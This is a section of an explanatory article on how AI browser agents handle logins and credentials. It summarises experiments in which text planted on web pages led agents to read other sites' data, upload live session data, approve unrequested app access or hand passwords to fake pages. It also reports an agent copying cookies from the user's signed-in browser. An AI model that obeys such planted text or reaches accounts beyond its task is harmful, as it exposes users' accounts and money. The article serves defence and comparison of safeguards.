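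### Other ways to misuse a signed-in session

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. An agent can get around this by opening both sites and carrying information between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, a planted instruction on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. If the account holder is signed in to her email in the same browser, a malicious tariff site might be able to reach it through the agent.

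An agent can also hand over the user's session. In another experiment by Malla and Siby, a shopping site showed an error, and a planted forum post described a fake fix that involved uploading the session data. The agents uploaded the live data in 32% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 61% to 64% with the other three models. The attacker could then have used the account without a password.

The test made this easier than usual because the shopping site provided its session data in a convenient form and the user had told the agent to look for fixes online and apply them. Safety instructions reduced the rate to zero for Sonnet 4.6 but barely lowered it for a team of GPT-5.2 agents.

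An agent might also grant new access from inside an account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text planted on a page could make browser agents authorise access never mentioned in the task. If an agent approves another app this way, the app may keep its access after the account holder logs out.

Newer models may be much harder to mislead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

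This is a large improvement on the rates in the older experiments, but it doesn't show that attacks will always fail. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. Real attackers can also keep changing their methods. A fake login page may contain no instructions for the agent to resist, so a model that ignores planted instructions could still give a password to the wrong site.

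### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Can the agent give away the credential? | What can a misled agent do after login? |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the password | Not if the product hides it from the agent, but the user may type it into a fake page | Most things the user could do in the account |
| Autofill with approval | Not normally, and the password manager also refuses to fill in the wrong site | Most things the user could do in the account |
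| A limited token | Yes, if the agent can read the token, but a thief gets only limited access | Only what the token's scope allows |
| A key of the agent's own | No, if a separate program keeps the key | Only what the user's mandate allows |

After login, a user has about the same protection whether they typed the password themselves or approved autofill. Autofill is safer on fake login pages, but it loses that advantage if the agent can open the password vault as a web page, as Comet did.

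A token is better at limiting what a misled agent can do. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an experiment that replayed the same agent actions with broad and narrow credentials. The agent made the same decision each time, and the credential's scope determined whether the action went through.

Similar limits are hard to impose on an agent that uses ordinary web pages. *Prismata* (2026), a proposed defence for web agents, starts from the principle that an agent should have only the abilities its task requires. But web pages mix buttons with reviews, advertisements and other text that strangers may have written. Software that tries to identify the buttons an agent needs has to read some of that text, so an attacker may be able to mislead the software as well as the agent.

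Tokens can also leak, as the Gmail test at Okta showed, so the agent shouldn't be able to read them. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault that their company, Corvic AI, makes for this purpose. The agent names a service, and separate software adds the key to the request. In all 16 checks, the vault behaved as intended, and the key didn't appear anywhere the researchers looked or reach any of the unrelated sites they tried.

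But hiding a key doesn't reduce what it can do. Kenney and colleagues rated various dangers on a scale up to 25, with and without the vault. The vault lowered their rating for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowered the rating for a key with too much access only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about their own company's product, not measured rates, but the difference makes sense because a key that can delete an account can still do so when the agent can't see it.

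Ganesan's design gives the agent its own key and a narrow mandate. It would offer the best protection against both dangers if it worked as proposed, but nobody has yet tested a full version by attacking it.

### Limiting the damage after login

Most websites don't offer agents a limited token, so users need other ways to limit what can go wrong in an ordinary session.

A short session gives an attacker less time. If the tariff comparison takes ten minutes and the session lasts eight hours, the account stays open seven hours and 50 minutes longer than needed. This matters more when the agent uses the same browser for other tasks, as it can with the saved sessions in ChatGPT's cloud browser. A short session does little to stop the agent from following a malicious instruction it reads during those ten minutes.

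The account holder can reduce the risk by having the agent sign in, note her current tariff and yearly consumption, and log out before it visits any comparison sites. The agent would then not be logged in to her utility account if it read a planted instruction on one of those sites. It could still reveal the figures it had noted, and it could sign in again unless she had also ended any password manager approval.

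A separate browser profile, with its own cookies and saved logins, keeps the agent away from accounts it doesn't need. If the user signs in only to her utility account in that profile, a planted instruction can't make the agent read her email there.

Hiding the password protects less if the agent can also read files or run commands on the computer. In one of Okta's tests, an agent opened a new Chrome profile that wasn't signed in to X, the social network. It then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the user's signed-in browser, and only a technical failure stopped it. It is safer to run an agent with that much access on a different machine or in a cloud browser.

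Asking the user to confirm important actions can stop a misled agent from changing the tariff, the password or the payment details, especially if the service itself requires the confirmation. But confirmation is less useful against theft of information. Comet, for example, sent the saved login to the attacker by opening a web page, which looked like normal browsing.

Users should therefore block agents from their most sensitive sites where the product allows it. The password vault should come first, followed by the bank and the main email account, unless a task needs one of them.

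After the task, logging out is usually better than clearing cookies, because it should end the session on the website's server. Clearing cookies only deletes the copies in the agent's browser, so the session may stay open, and a thief who has already copied the cookie could keep using it. After logging out, the user can then clear the cookies too, in case the site didn't handle the logout properly. Neither step undoes changes the agent made or removes apps it authorised, so the user should also check the account for those.

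### The missing figures on real losses

The experiments measure how often an attack works once an agent encounters it. The risk to users also depends on how often agents encounter attacks, which the experiments don't measure.

Suppose an agent gives away the password on 20% of fake login pages. If one login in 10,000 leads to a fake page, the agent will leak one password in every 50,000 logins. If one in 100 does, it will leak one in every 500. We can't determine from the published studies which rate of fake pages is more realistic.

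A useful public record would count logins by agents, leaked credentials, unauthorised actions and the money that users lost and didn't recover. It would also list each sign-in method separately, since a leak of a password pasted into a chat is little evidence about the safety of autofill. Agent companies know how many logins their products make, but banks and shops know more about the losses, so the companies, banks and shops would have to combine their data. Banks would first have to get better at recognising agents.

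Researchers also haven't run the same attacks against all four arrangements. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step for their work would be to run an established set of attacks on agents that use the vault. A wider comparison could test each arrangement with the same model and task, and record whether the credential leaked, whether private data leaked, whether the agent took an unwanted action, and whether it finished the user's task.
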